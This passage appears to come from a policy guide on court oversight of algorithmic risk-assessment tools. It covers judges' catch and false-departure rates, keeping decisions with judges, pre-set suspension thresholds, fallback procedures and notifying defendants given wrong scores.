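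A court's response should depend on which rate is poor. If the catch rate is low, it can give judges more time or better information and test them again. If the false departure rate is high, it can show judges the correct recommendations they tend to reject. It should not order court B's judges to follow the tool, even though they would make fewer mistakes if they did, because each defendant is entitled to a judge's own decision. If neither rate improves, the court has to ask whether the tool would be acceptable without effective oversight, since that is how it is operating. Green argues that an agency should improve or stop using a tool it does not trust without frequent human correction.

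The court should write down the conditions for suspending the tool before introducing it, while nobody yet depends on it. One condition could be that more than 2% of recalculated scores are wrong, and another that judges make more mistakes with the tool than without it. Setting the figures in advance matters more than their exact values. The court also needs a way to work without the tool, and should practise it at least once a year. Otherwise, it may face a seven-month delay like the Dutch probation service did.

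A court that finds a serious fault in a tool should tell each defendant whose score was wrong and let those still in custody ask for a new hearing, because withdrawing the tool doesn't help the people it has already affected. To find them, the court should store the inputs, software version and output for every case from the first day of use.
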